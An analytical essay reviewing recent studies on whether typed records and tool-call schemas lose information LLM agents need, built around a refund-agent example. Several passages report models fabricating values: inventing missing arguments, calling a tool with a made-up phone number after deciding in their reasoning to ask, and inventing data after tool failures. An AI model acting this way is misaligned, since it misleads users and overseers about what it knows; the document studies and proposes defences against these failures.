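When this holds, some rule can reach the right decision from the record every time. When it fails, no rule can, because any rule has to treat the two tickets alike. The best it can do is pick, for each record $r$, the decision that is right most often:

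$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_r P(r)\, \max_d P\big(d^*(x) = d \mid f(x) = r\big)$$

If 95% of the tickets that produce a certain record deserve a refusal and 5% deserve a refund, the best rule for deciding from that record is to refuse them all, which gets 5% wrong. Using a smarter model to decide from the record wouldn't lower that error rate.

Whether a record contains enough information depends on the decision. The four-field record is enough to count how many customers asked for a refund this month, but not to decide whether to pay one.

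### A correct record and a wrong refusal

Suppose a customer sends the shop one of these two tickets on 6 April, and the developer has told the model to enter the courier's date as the delivery date.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | "Order 48213. The courier delivered the blender on 4 March and the jug is cracked. Refund please." | "Order 48213. The courier's site gives delivery as 4 March, but he took it to the wrong building and I got it on 9 March. The jug is cracked. Refund please." |
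| delivery_date | 4 March | 4 March |
| Other fields | 48213, negative, true | 48213, negative, true |
| Program's decision | refuse (33 days) | refuse (33 days) |
| What the shop's staff would do | refuse | grant (28 days) |

The second record is valid and follows the developer's instruction. A source check would find 4 March described as the delivery date in the ticket, and a lookup in the order system would return the same date. The program still refuses a refund that the shop's own staff would pay, because the record has no field for the note about the wrong building.

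Entering 9 March instead would fix this ticket, but the record would omit the disagreement with the courier, which the shop might want to know about before it believes the customer.

### No field, no room, or too soon

Even a schema that works well can lose a **fact with no field**. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that a team tried the Postgres database, found it too slow, and switched to Redis. The schema has fields for the component, the database and its status, so it stores Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. An agent that later needs to know which database the team uses can look it up without any risk of answering "Postgres". But the schema has no field for the reason, so an agent deciding whether to try Postgres again on faster machines would know only that the team had rejected it.

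A type can also **drop a qualifier**. If a customer writes that the parcel came "around 4 March, give or take a week", a date field can store 4 March but not the doubt. In *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026), a system that fills in a medical form, fixed rules turn a heart rate of 105 beats per minute into "tachycardic", meaning fast. That is all the form asks for, but it wouldn't be enough to decide how urgently to treat the patient, since a heart rate of 150 would get the same label.

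**Ambiguity settled too early** is harder to spot, because the record looks precise. Suppose the customer writes "it came on 3/4". That means 3 April (three days ago) in Britain and 4 March (33 days ago) in the United States. Another line of the ticket might show that the customer puts the day first, such as a mention of an order placed on "28/2". But if the model misses that clue and enters 4 March, the program can't correct the date. Petrov and colleagues argue that storing a wrong value is worse than misreading the text while answering, because the stored value affects every later use rather than a single answer.

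Settling a question early is sometimes right, though. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) describes a memory system that converts relative dates to calendar dates as it reads. If a user wrote on 20 January 2023 about losing a job "yesterday", the system stores 19 January. Months later, "yesterday" would mean nothing without the date of the message. The system can also leave a question open. When a woman's mother and husband give different banks for the same $15,000 transfer, it stores both instructions as separate entries, and a fixed check reports the conflict.

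All three kinds of loss can happen even when the model extracts exactly what the developer asked for. Extraction errors, where the field exists but the model leaves it empty, need different remedies. Experiments that compare records with text usually measure these errors and the three kinds of loss together.

### The same model with and without the text

The most direct comparison comes from *Gentags*, an anonymous submission to the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPT-4o decided whether to recommend each of 50 venues to four imaginary customers, including a worker who needs a quick lunch and a fan who wants to watch sport. The model answered "recommend", "borderline" or "reject" after reading either the venue's full Google Maps reviews or only its "gentags", short phrases such as "fast service" that a language model had written from the reviews. Each decision was the majority of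 five attempts.

| What GPT-4o received | Same decision as with the full reviews (%) |
|---|---|
| Gentags | 79.5 |
| Gentags, cut to the number of RAKE phrases | 74.9 |
| RAKE keywords | 61.6 |
| YAKE keywords | 58.5 |
| TF-IDF keywords | 52.3 |

The three alternatives are statistical methods that pick out words and phrases without a language model, so they are weak baselines. The researchers didn't test a summary written by a language model, and they acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from having a model write the tags. The test's rules probably favored gentags too. GPT-4o had to treat a requirement as met only if a tag exactly matched a phrase on a fixed list, and the list contains phrases like "fast service" and "sports bar", which are much more like gentags than like keyword fragments.

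Compared with the full reviews, the tags changed about one decision in five. Some of that is noise in the judging. When Claude Sonnet 4 repeated the experiment, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 83.9% of decisions made from the full reviews. But in 33 of the 41 mismatches, the tags included both good and bad points and GPT-4o switched to "borderline", which it chose 23.0% of the time with tags and 12.5% with reviews. A list containing "fast service" and "slow service" doesn't show whether nine reviewers wrote the first and one wrote the second. Types didn't cause this flattened qualifier, since gentags are free phrases with no schema.

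Records did much better in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The study uses 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal documents and research papers. For each question, GPT-4o chose a structure (a table, a graph or a set of text excerpts), decided what it should contain, and filled it in step by step. Four models then answered from either the documents or the structure, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost by using the structure instead of the documents.

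| Task | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a detail | +3.1 | +3.8 | −11.8 | −10.9 |
| Comparing items | +12.4 | +1.1 | +12.8 | +0.4 |
| Sorting items into groups | +24.8 | +25.1 | +23.8 | +21.2 |
| Multi-step inference | −1.4 | −8.3 | −3.5 | +6.5 |
| Overall | +12.4 | +8.8 | +9.0 | +8.5 |

The two strongest models lost 11 to 12 points at locating details, though Liang and colleagues call the losses slight. GPT-4o's share of perfect answers at locating details fell from 62% to 33%. The share of perfect answers fell for all four models on both locating details and multi-step inference, even where the average score rose.

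In one failure, the model was asked which company had $30,179 in accounts receivable. The right answer was CirTran Corp, but the extracted table had "None" in that company's row, so the model replied that no company matched. The table had a column for the figure, so the error was in the extraction, not the schema. A model with the documents could still have found the number.

The gains may be larger than an agent would get, because GPT-4o designed each structure after seeing the question, whereas the refund schema exists before any ticket arrives. The method description also lists the correct answer among the inputs to the extraction step, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers removed it for this comparison. Some document sets ran to 250,000 tokens, more than any of the four models can read at once, so part of the benefit may come from processing the documents in pieces. This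 can't explain all of the benefit, because structures also raised scores by 2 to 7 points on four other question sets with much shorter documents. Chinese public research grants funded the work.

Overall, structure helped most when the answer required collecting many facts from long documents, and hurt when the answer depended on one detail. A refund decision is much closer to the second case. The ticket is five sentences long, so a record has little irrelevant text to remove, and a single clause can change the outcome.

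### When the record replaces the text for good

An agent with a long-term memory has a harder version of this problem, because it writes the record before anyone knows what question will come up. Petrov and colleagues use a result from information theory to show why storing summaries is risky. Let $X$ be the original text, $Z$ what the system stores, and $A$ the answer to some future question. The data-processing inequality states that

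$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X)$$

where $I(A; X)$ measures how much $X$ reveals about $A$. The stored version can't reveal more about the answer than the text did.

The same inequality applies to the typed records that Petrov and colleagues recommend in place of summaries. The two sides are equal only if $Z$ keeps all the information in $X$ about $A$, which is the probabilistic form of sufficiency. Petrov and colleagues argue that a schema specifies in advance which facts the record must keep, so a program can detect when a required one is missing. This helps only with questions the designer expected, and they list among their limitations that the schema must match the intended queries.

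(The inequality limits what a perfect reader could do. Real models get lost in long texts, which is how Liang and colleagues could find higher scores with less information.)

Petrov and colleagues work for xmemory, which sells a memory system of this kind. They tested it on invented records about employees, companies and projects, including updates such as a promotion or a company changing its name, and on three similar datasets for education, medicine and finance. The system reached an F1 of 97.1%, compared with 80.2% to 87.2% for rival memory products. But the test didn't include a model that read the full text, so it doesn't show what the records lost. The test also contains few facts without a field, and its questions concern the same kinds of facts that the schemas cover, such as job titles and project dates. A high score therefore shows that the system fills in and updates its fields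 well, but it is little evidence of sufficiency.

Li, who works at Pine AI, reports a more direct figure for User as Code, a system that extracts a list of facts from each conversation and never deletes them. From time to time, a model rewrites the whole list as typed Python objects, such as a passport with an expiry date. In an audit of five long conversations, this rewriting lost 18 of 10,273 facts, or 0.18%.

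That number leaves out the first extraction, from conversation to facts, where a model selects which facts to record. The audit also counted a fact as dropped only if none of its distinctive words, such as rare nouns and numbers, appeared in the code. If the code kept the word "penicillin" but not the severity of the allergy, the audit could count the fact as preserved. In the conversation with the most facts, the model condensed 2,553 facts into 6,329 characters of code, or about two and a half characters per fact. Many of the facts surely repeat one another, but code that short can't contain nearly all of what they said, so the true loss must be much higher than 0.18%.

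### Nine fields or 134

Adding a missing field to the record gives the model another field that it can fill in wrongly on every ticket.

Suppose 5 of the shop's next 1,000 tickets mention a promise from staff, and a new field for promises captures 4 of them. If the model also records a promise that isn't there in 1% of the other 995 tickets, it adds about 10 false promises. A program that pays out on any recorded promise would then correct 4 decisions and could make about 10 others wrong. The field would be worth having only if the model recorded false promises less often, or if the program sent tickets with a recorded promise to a person instead of paying out.

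Zabolotnii's medical form has 134 items about patients with shortness of breath. A typical clinical note gives a value for only about 12 of them, so a model filling in the form could invent values for more than 120 others. LLM StructCore has the model first write a summary with nine broad free-text fields, such as vital signs, medications and symptoms. A program that doesn't use a language model then turns the summary into the 134 items.

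Free text keeps qualifiers that a yes/no field would drop, and the program uses them. Its rule for active cancer requires a word for cancer and a sign that the disease is current, such as chemotherapy, so "family history of cancer" doesn't count. The program couldn't have applied this rule if the model had written only "active cancer: yes". Rules of this kind reduced false entries on four risky items from 46 to 14 across 80 notes.

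The program also can't recover a fact that the model left out of the summary. In the Italian notes, it missed a foreign body in the airway 11 times because the summaries omitted it. Zabolotnii attributes over 85% of errors to such omissions, but that doesn't match the paper's own counts. With the best model on the English notes, the system missed 128 items and made 170 false entries, so omissions were 43% of the errors.

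On 200 unseen notes, the system's F1 was 0.63, while the best entry in the same competition scored 0.68. Zabolotnii didn't score a version that asks the model for all 134 items directly, and reports only that a small model often produced invalid JSON when asked for them all. So nine fields were easier to fill in than 134, but nobody has measured whether they led to a more accurate form.

A designer can keep the few fields that the rules need and still preserve some of the lost information by adding a short quotation from the text beside each one. For the refund agent, a quotation beside the delivery date would often include the words "but he took it to the wrong building", though a rule or a person would still have to act on them.

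### What the program gains by not reading the text

Giving the deciding model the whole ticket would avoid these losses, but it would bring back the problems that led developers to use records. A model can miss a relevant fact in a text, or apply an exception to one customer and fail to apply it to the next, whereas a fixed rule applies its exceptions to every record in the same way.

In Li's main example, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy and, ten months later, a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. The typed memory lists the drug class for both. A short function compares the classes each time the memory changes and raises an alert without anyone asking. An agent that searches its old conversations would first have to decide to search for allergies.

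Li tested this with 40 scenarios in which the system should warn the user about something, such as a passport that expires too soon after a trip. The system gave the right warning in all 40 with its fixed checks, but in only 21 with the same typed memory and no checks, so most of the benefit came from the checks, not the types. In 20 harder scenarios, the system with checks succeeded in 17 and a model given the complete text succeeded in 11. Mem0, a rival product that stores facts as plain text, succeeded in 16, which is too close to 17 to show a difference. Li also wrote the scenarios, which involve the kinds of conflict that typed fields handle well.

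Records are also good for counting. When Li asked 100 questions such as how many trips a user took in a year, a model that could run code on typed records got 99 right. A model that read all the raw records got 94 right without a code tool and 100 with one. The inputs were already tidy records, so the test doesn't measure any information lost in reading prose.

Consistency helps only if the rule is sound because, as Li points out, a faulty check gives the same faulty result every time. A rule can also apply only the exceptions that somebody wrote down and gave a field, so the refund program will refuse everyone whose parcel went to the wrong building.

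### Putting some of the text back

Designers have three main ways to recover what the record leaves out. The evidence for them is uneven.

**A free-text notes field** gives the model a place for facts that fit nowhere else. In the audited conversations, the model in Li's system created 423 notes and only 37 typed objects. In an earlier version that updated its code after each conversation, the model put facts in notes instead of typing them properly, which Li calls an "escape hatch". Notes weaken the record because a fixed check that compares drug classes can't find an allergy described in a note. Li didn't compare the system with and without notes, so their benefit is untested. In the refund program, the simplest way to use notes would be to send any ticket that has one to a person, but this works only if the model doesn't write a note on every ticket.

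**Access to the original text** has better support. To answer a question, Li's system gives the model the typed code, the 20 most relevant facts from the list, and the 10 most relevant pieces of the original conversation. Li removed each in turn and measured accuracy on 300 questions about long conversations.

| Removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0 |
| Typed code | 76.7 |
| Original text | 70.7 |
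| List of facts | 68.7 |

Removing the original text lowered the score by 7.3 points and removing the fact list lowered it by 9.3. Removing the typed code lowered it by only 1.3, which could easily be chance, so the typed code was the least useful of the three for recalling what somebody said. In Li's headline result, the system scored 78.8% on 600 questions, compared with 79.8% for a model that had the full conversations, but the system still had access to much of that text. Li didn't test the typed code alone.

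Li's method searches for text that resembles the question rather than linking each field to the passage behind it. Petrov and colleagues store a coarser link, from each record to the session it came from, and don't measure its effect. A link from field to passage would help with the second refund ticket, because 4 March is mentioned in the same sentence as the wrong building. It wouldn't help with a promise in a different paragraph, since no field would point there.

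**A second reading** of the text is the least tested of the three. In Liang and colleagues' method, a model judges whether the structure contains enough to answer the question and extracts again if it doesn't, but they don't compare results with and without this step. Amazon's researchers found large gains in PARSE from checking records and retrying, but they scored only the fields in the schema, so their results don't cover facts that have no field.

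Deciding when to reread the ticket is hard. A null delivery date is an easy trigger, but it misses the cases that matter most here, such as the second refund ticket, where every field has a value and the record gives no reason to reread. A better trigger would be to give a model the ticket, the record and the refund rule and ask whether the ticket contains anything missing from the record that could change the decision. None of these studies tested that approach. A shop could test it with pairs of tickets like the two above, counting how many of the altered tickets the model flags and how many ordinary ones it flags needlessly.

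The model that rereads the ticket should be able to hold a refund for a person to review, but not to grant or refuse one. A false alarm would then take some staff time, and a missed problem would leave the decision unchanged.

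## Do typed tool calls stop agents from acting on unsupported arguments?

A tool call is a typed record that a program executes. Suppose the refund agent can call a tool, issue_refund, which takes an order number, an amount, a currency and a reason. If the call passes the schema check, the shop's software pays the customer, usually before anyone has checked the call. With an ordinary record, somebody might still notice an invented amount at a later step, before the shop pays.

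### What the schema check rejects

Models sometimes call tools that don't exist or add arguments that a tool doesn't have. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tried to provoke such calls from ten models that had ten tools for tasks such as sending email and transferring funds. When the models wrote their calls as plain JSON, they named nonexistent tools 34 times. When they used a hosted service's tool-calling interface, which receives the schema of every tool, they did so 3 times, and all three calls came from small open models.

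Ordinary code can reject these calls by checking that the tool exists, that it accepts every argument the model supplied, that no required argument is missing, and that each value has the right type. In Iyer's tests, this check rejected all 322 calls that Iyer counted as hallucinated. As Iyer acknowledges, that result follows from the definitions, because the study used the same list of tools to label the calls and to reject them.

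A refund of 60 pounds for a blender that cost 40 would pass this check, and it wouldn't have counted as hallucinated in the study. Iyer similarly proves that a check that uses only the schema can't distinguish a correct call from one whose arguments were meant for another tool but happen to fit the schema.

Making tool calls easier to execute can also make agents less safe. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven agent benchmarks to a shared system with a structured interface for tool calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate on database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because fewer calls failed to parse. But on a safety benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B behaved safely in 21.0% of interactions, down from 31.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B in 22.9%, down from 37.3%. After reading some transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the new interface let more actions run, including harmful ones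 that bad formatting would have stopped. The move also changed the prompts, so the interface may not explain the whole drop.

### Valid calls with the wrong duration

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Each request stated the duration, attendee, topic, date and start time, and the model had to return a call with those arguments. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in the other constrained decoding enforced the schema. Every call was valid in both conditions, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with constrained decoding.

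| Result | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Wrong duration only | 8 | 102 |
| Wrong topic only | 7 | 0 |
| Several wrong arguments | 2 | 2 |

In one case the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model entered 180 minutes. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. Searching the request for "180" would have caught the error.

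The drop is large, but it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and one request template. Ray also reports 91.5% for delayed packaging, which means solving the task first and formatting the answer afterwards. This score had to match the prompted condition's because software took the answers from that condition and wrote them out again, so it isn't separate evidence that delayed packaging works.

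The cause is unclear. The model's prompted calls were already valid, so the decoder had no invalid calls to fix, and the theorem from Nguyen and colleagues implies that masking alone can't make a correct, permitted call less likely. The two runs probably differed in some other way. For example, the engine may have allowed only one field order or spacing style, which would have blocked calls that a validator accepts. Ray didn't repeat the calendar test on a second engine. I think the result is a reason to test the exact software an agent will use, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how much schemas harm tool calls.

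In Ray's main experiment, which is broader, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key.

| Output | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid | 38.5 | 0.0 |

Enforcement barely changed the share of usable answers. It mainly turned invalid outputs into valid wrong ones, which an agent would act on instead of rejecting. Ray emphasises a fall in answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the 19.7% includes correct answers in JSON that a program couldn't use.

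Results also varied widely around the average. Usable answers fell by 6.1 and 12.6 points for two Qwen models and rose by about 16 for SmolLM2, which had often produced invalid JSON without enforcement. Ray's measure, the "constraint tax", counts any gain as zero. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 15.3 points, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models.

### Values the user never gave

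In the calendar test, the right value was always in the request, but agents also have to handle requests that leave something out. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed one detail from users' requests and compared the resulting calls with the original correct ones. Across four models, including GPT-4o-mini, the arguments strayed from the task in 42% to 59% of cases. The models omitted needed information in only 3% to 10%, so they usually supplied some value for the missing detail.

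Some of those errors would have happened anyway. When Xiong and colleagues changed only the naming style of the fields in the tools' results, arguments deviated in 1% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The conversations also had only one turn, so the models couldn't get an answer from the user. All four models are now old.

The same study shows that incorrect types can cause errors. When the researchers changed the data types in the tools' documentation, the arguments were wrong in 14% to 49% of cases. If a developer mistakenly declares an order number as an integer, a model may therefore pass the wrong number even if it read the ticket correctly.

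Newer work tests models that can ask the user for missing values. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user had supplied a required value. When the value was missing, the model noted this in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked the user only 65% of the time. In one example, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but gave no phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for it, then called the tool with the number +1234567890 instead.

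In 17.4% of the responses where the model noticed the missing value in its reasoning and decided to ask or take some other step first, it made the call anyway. Qwen3.5-9B's output also contradicted its reasoning when it padded lists in Barali and Paudel's tests. A model may therefore write that a value is missing and still fail to act on it. Ordinary code could enforce the model's decision, but only if the model records it in a field that the code can read.

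Training data offers a partial explanation. Lu and colleagues estimated that in two of the common tool-use datasets they examined, about 87% of the reference answers make a call immediately and fewer than 3% ask the user something. They built a new dataset with more cases that require asking, looking something up, declining or stopping. With the same training method, the new data raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of when to call, ask or decline from 66.9% to 71.7%.

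Their full method also compares the model's reasoning and actions under both versions of a conversation. After this training, the model asked in 83.2% of the responses where it identified a missing value, up from 68.8%, and made calls that contradicted its own decision in 4.5% of cases, down from 17.4%. When no tool was available, rewarding the same model for task success alone raised the rate of invented tool calls from 59.8% to 62.2%, while the full method lowered it to 56.1%. Lu and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their figures don't show how often the strongest current models make these mistakes.

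### Tools that return nothing usable

Even if the agent looks up a missing delivery date instead of guessing, the order system may not have the date. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model tells the user when a lookup fails. They asked the model for exact values held in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made every call return something unusable.

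They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that the tool's result couldn't support it, or if it declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a company policy. With a typical system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.1% of the 688 questions in the main analysis, and nearly all of these responses were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

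| Tool result | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 |
| Value replaced by garbled characters | 23.3 |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6 |
| Needed field missing | 14.0 |
| Empty result | 8.1 |
| Cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| Error or timeout, reported as an error | 0.0 |

In every row but the last, the tool reported success. The model was always honest when the tool reported a failure, but much less reliable when it had to infer one.

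The top row may overstate the danger. Sethi and colleagues count responses that repeat a placeholder, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", as fabrications along with invented numbers, and don't report how many there were. A customer would probably notice a redacted balance. The schema of the agent's next call would also reject "[REDACTED]" as a date, but it would accept an invented one.

The best remedy they tried was an instruction to begin the answer with a status line, either OK or FAILED. It cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. An added instruction to verify the result, which named no fallback, cut them only to 6.5%. The status line is in effect a typed record with one field, and FAILED is its escape value.

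Sethi and colleagues attribute the effect to the named failure state. But the instruction also listed the kinds of result that count as failures, and that list may have contributed to it. A more serious gap is that every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. A developer would need to test the same instruction with working tools before relying on it.

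Code can solve part of the problem before the model reads anything. Gemini reported failures honestly when the tool returned an error, so Sethi and colleagues propose turning silent failures into explicit ones, though they haven't tested this. Most of these failures are visible in the form of the data, so a schema for the tool's *result* would catch them. If the order system must return a date, a validator can reject "[REDACTED]", garbled characters, null and a missing field, and send the model an error. It couldn't detect that a properly formatted date was out of date.

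### Judging an argument before the call runs

A developer may add a second model that checks each argument before the call runs, but the check needs a rule for what counts as support. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, includes a prompt that requires the checker to accept only values that appear verbatim in the permitted sources and to reject typical defaults that those sources don't mention. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, allows standard defaults, reasonable inferences and simple arithmetic. If a shop subtracts £5 postage from a £40 order, only the second rule allows a refund of £35.

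Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, examined how checking models treat correct values of different origins. They sort values into five "derivation paths" by comparing each value with the text of the conversation and the tool's schema. A value belongs to the first path that fits. Here is how the paths would apply to the refund agent:

| Path | Where the value comes from | Example |
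|---|---|---|
| Visible | Text that the judge can see | Order number 48213, from the ticket |
| History-only | Earlier text that the software cut from the judge's input | A payment ID from a long lookup result |
| Format | Text that matches after a change of format | "2 March" entered as "02-Mar" |
| Default | A default written in the schema | Currency "GBP" |
| No source | No match in the text or schema | Reason "damaged", inferred from "the jug was cracked" |

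The judges saw only the last few steps of a conversation and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, since agent software often shortens old results to save space. For each judge, Ma and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments. If $A_\tau(p)$ is the share of correct values on path $p$ that the judge accepts, the derivation gap is

$$\text{Gap}_\tau(p) = A_\tau(\text{visible}) - A_\tau(p)$$

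All seven judges had a gap on each of the main paths tested. The gap ranged from 14 to 51 points for defaults, 56 to 81 points for history-only values, and 23 to 32 points for values with no source. A judge with a gap of 56 points would block many correct refunds because the payment ID came from a lookup that was no longer visible to the judge.

The judges lacked the information to assess history-only values, and giving three of them the full history narrowed the gap by 38 to 63 points. Their distrust of values with no source was partly reasonable, because only 45% of those values were correct in that dataset, compared with 97.5% of visible values.

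The results for defaults are harder to explain. The software had cut nothing from the input, and the default was in the schema that the judge read. Default values were correct 77% of the time, about the same as visible ones. Repeating the default in the input changed acceptance by at most 6 points. Stating that the default applied in this case, and why, did help.

Judges also accepted wrong values because those values were visible. In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues moved the right value into a list of eight entries in a tool result and changed only the order of the list. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 50%). Four judges scored 92% to nearly 100% when the right entry was visible, but only 40% to 49% when it was past the point where the result was cut off. In the latter case, they usually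 preferred a wrong value that was still visible.

### A reference written without the proposed value

To fix this, Ma and colleagues first have another model work out the answer. This model reads the full history and the tool's schema but not the proposed value. For each argument, it outputs the expected value and its source, or reports that the history doesn't determine one. The judge then reads this reference alongside its usual shortened input. On the controlled test, all four judges rose to at least 98%.

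The next table gives AUROC, in percent, on multi-step tasks with long tool results. CLM and Jev are models that return only a score. RevisEval is an earlier method that uses a model to read the proposed call and write a revised version for the judge.

| Judge | Usual input | Full history | RevisEval | Derived reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4 | – | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Jev | 75.0 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
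| Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 66.9 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9 | 85.5 | 93.5 | 95.1 |

Most of the gain comes from giving the judge a worked answer, since RevisEval, which also does this, achieves most of the same gain. The case for hiding the proposed value from the reference writer is weaker than I expected. When the reference writer could see the value, it endorsed wrong values up to six times as often. Overall scores were lower on two benchmarks but higher on the one in this table.

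A judge with a reference depends on the reference being right. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one from a real model's call, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58. If the reference writer and the refund agent both misread "2 March" as the delivery date, the judge will probably approve the mistake. Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge. They didn't test general-purpose frontier models as judges.

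### Does a typed step before the call help?

Few experiments compare the same agent with and without a typed step before it acts. *From State to Action* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system, OODA-Tool, first fills in a record of the task's goal, the current values, the evidence for those values, and the constraints. It then chooses one of five modes, such as calling a tool or asking for clarification. Next it plans which tools to call, and then it writes the arguments. A controller checks each step and blocks tool calls if the chosen mode is to ask for clarification.

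They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same set of conversations. A turn with a tool call counts as a success only if the tool and all its arguments match the reference. The table shows success rates for three of the sizes, in percent.

| Method | 0.6B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call written directly | 78.2 | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| Free-form thought, then call | 65.4 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| Separate planner, caller and summariser | 82.9 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
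| Typed steps and call in one output | 83.9 | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| Typed steps, each with its own fine-tuning | 85.1 | 89.5 | 94.9 |

The first and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods use a single model call. The typed steps added 3.7 to 5.8 points across the five sizes. Types may not be the reason for this improvement, because the typed versions also learned from extra labels marking what the user had supplied and what was missing, and they generated more text before acting.

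Free-form thought is meant to control for the extra writing, but it is a weak baseline because it did worse than calling directly at every size. The three-role system separates planning from calling without using Guo and colleagues' typed steps, and it scored within a point of the fourth row at every size. Most of the benefit could therefore come from deciding what to do before writing the arguments.

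A task can also fail because the agent misread an argument or chose the wrong tool, not only because it invented an argument, so these task success figures don't measure how many unsupported arguments the typed steps prevented. By default, every step could still read the whole conversation as well as the typed record, which makes this a record-plus-text design.

A better test would give one model the same complete and incomplete requests in four conditions: calling the tool directly, first writing a free-text note of what it knows and what is missing, writing the same note as a typed record, and writing the typed record with code that blocks the call if a required value is missing. Comparing the last two conditions would separate the effect of the types from that of the block. Researchers would need to count needless questions as well as unsupported arguments.

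### Sources and questions in the call record

Types describe what a value looks like, but the derivation paths suggest that a program also needs to know where it came from. The refund agent could submit its call like this:

| Argument | Value | Stated source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_number | 48213 | Ticket | Find it in the ticket |
| amount | 40.00 | Price in the order lookup | Compare with the stored lookup result |
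| currency | GBP | Schema default | Compare with the schema |
| reason | damaged | Inferred from "the jug was cracked" | Ask a model or a person |

Ordinary code can do the first three checks. It can read the complete lookup result and the schema, so it avoids the judges' problems with shortened text and default values. Only the inferred value needs judgement. A shop could require a person to approve inferred amounts but not inferred reason codes, since a wrong reason code does less harm.

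A genuine source can still be the wrong one, as when an order date is entered as a delivery date. If the customer has two orders, the toaster's price will pass the check as easily as the blender's. Evidence a model gathers to support a proposed value has the same weakness. When Ma and colleagues showed four judges the text around 59 wrong values that appeared earlier in the history, three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them. A reference written without the proposed value is more useful here, because it addresses which order the customer meant.

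The record also needs to allow actions other than a refund. If the agent's software forces it to call issue_refund, the model can't ask a question even when it has identified one in its reasoning. The developer could instead let the model end each turn by issuing a refund, looking something up, asking the customer, or passing the ticket to staff. Qwen3-8B often failed to ask even when it could, so the software should also refuse to run issue_refund while any required argument is null or has no stated source. A model could still get past that rule by citing a false source, but the code would catch this for the first three arguments in the table.
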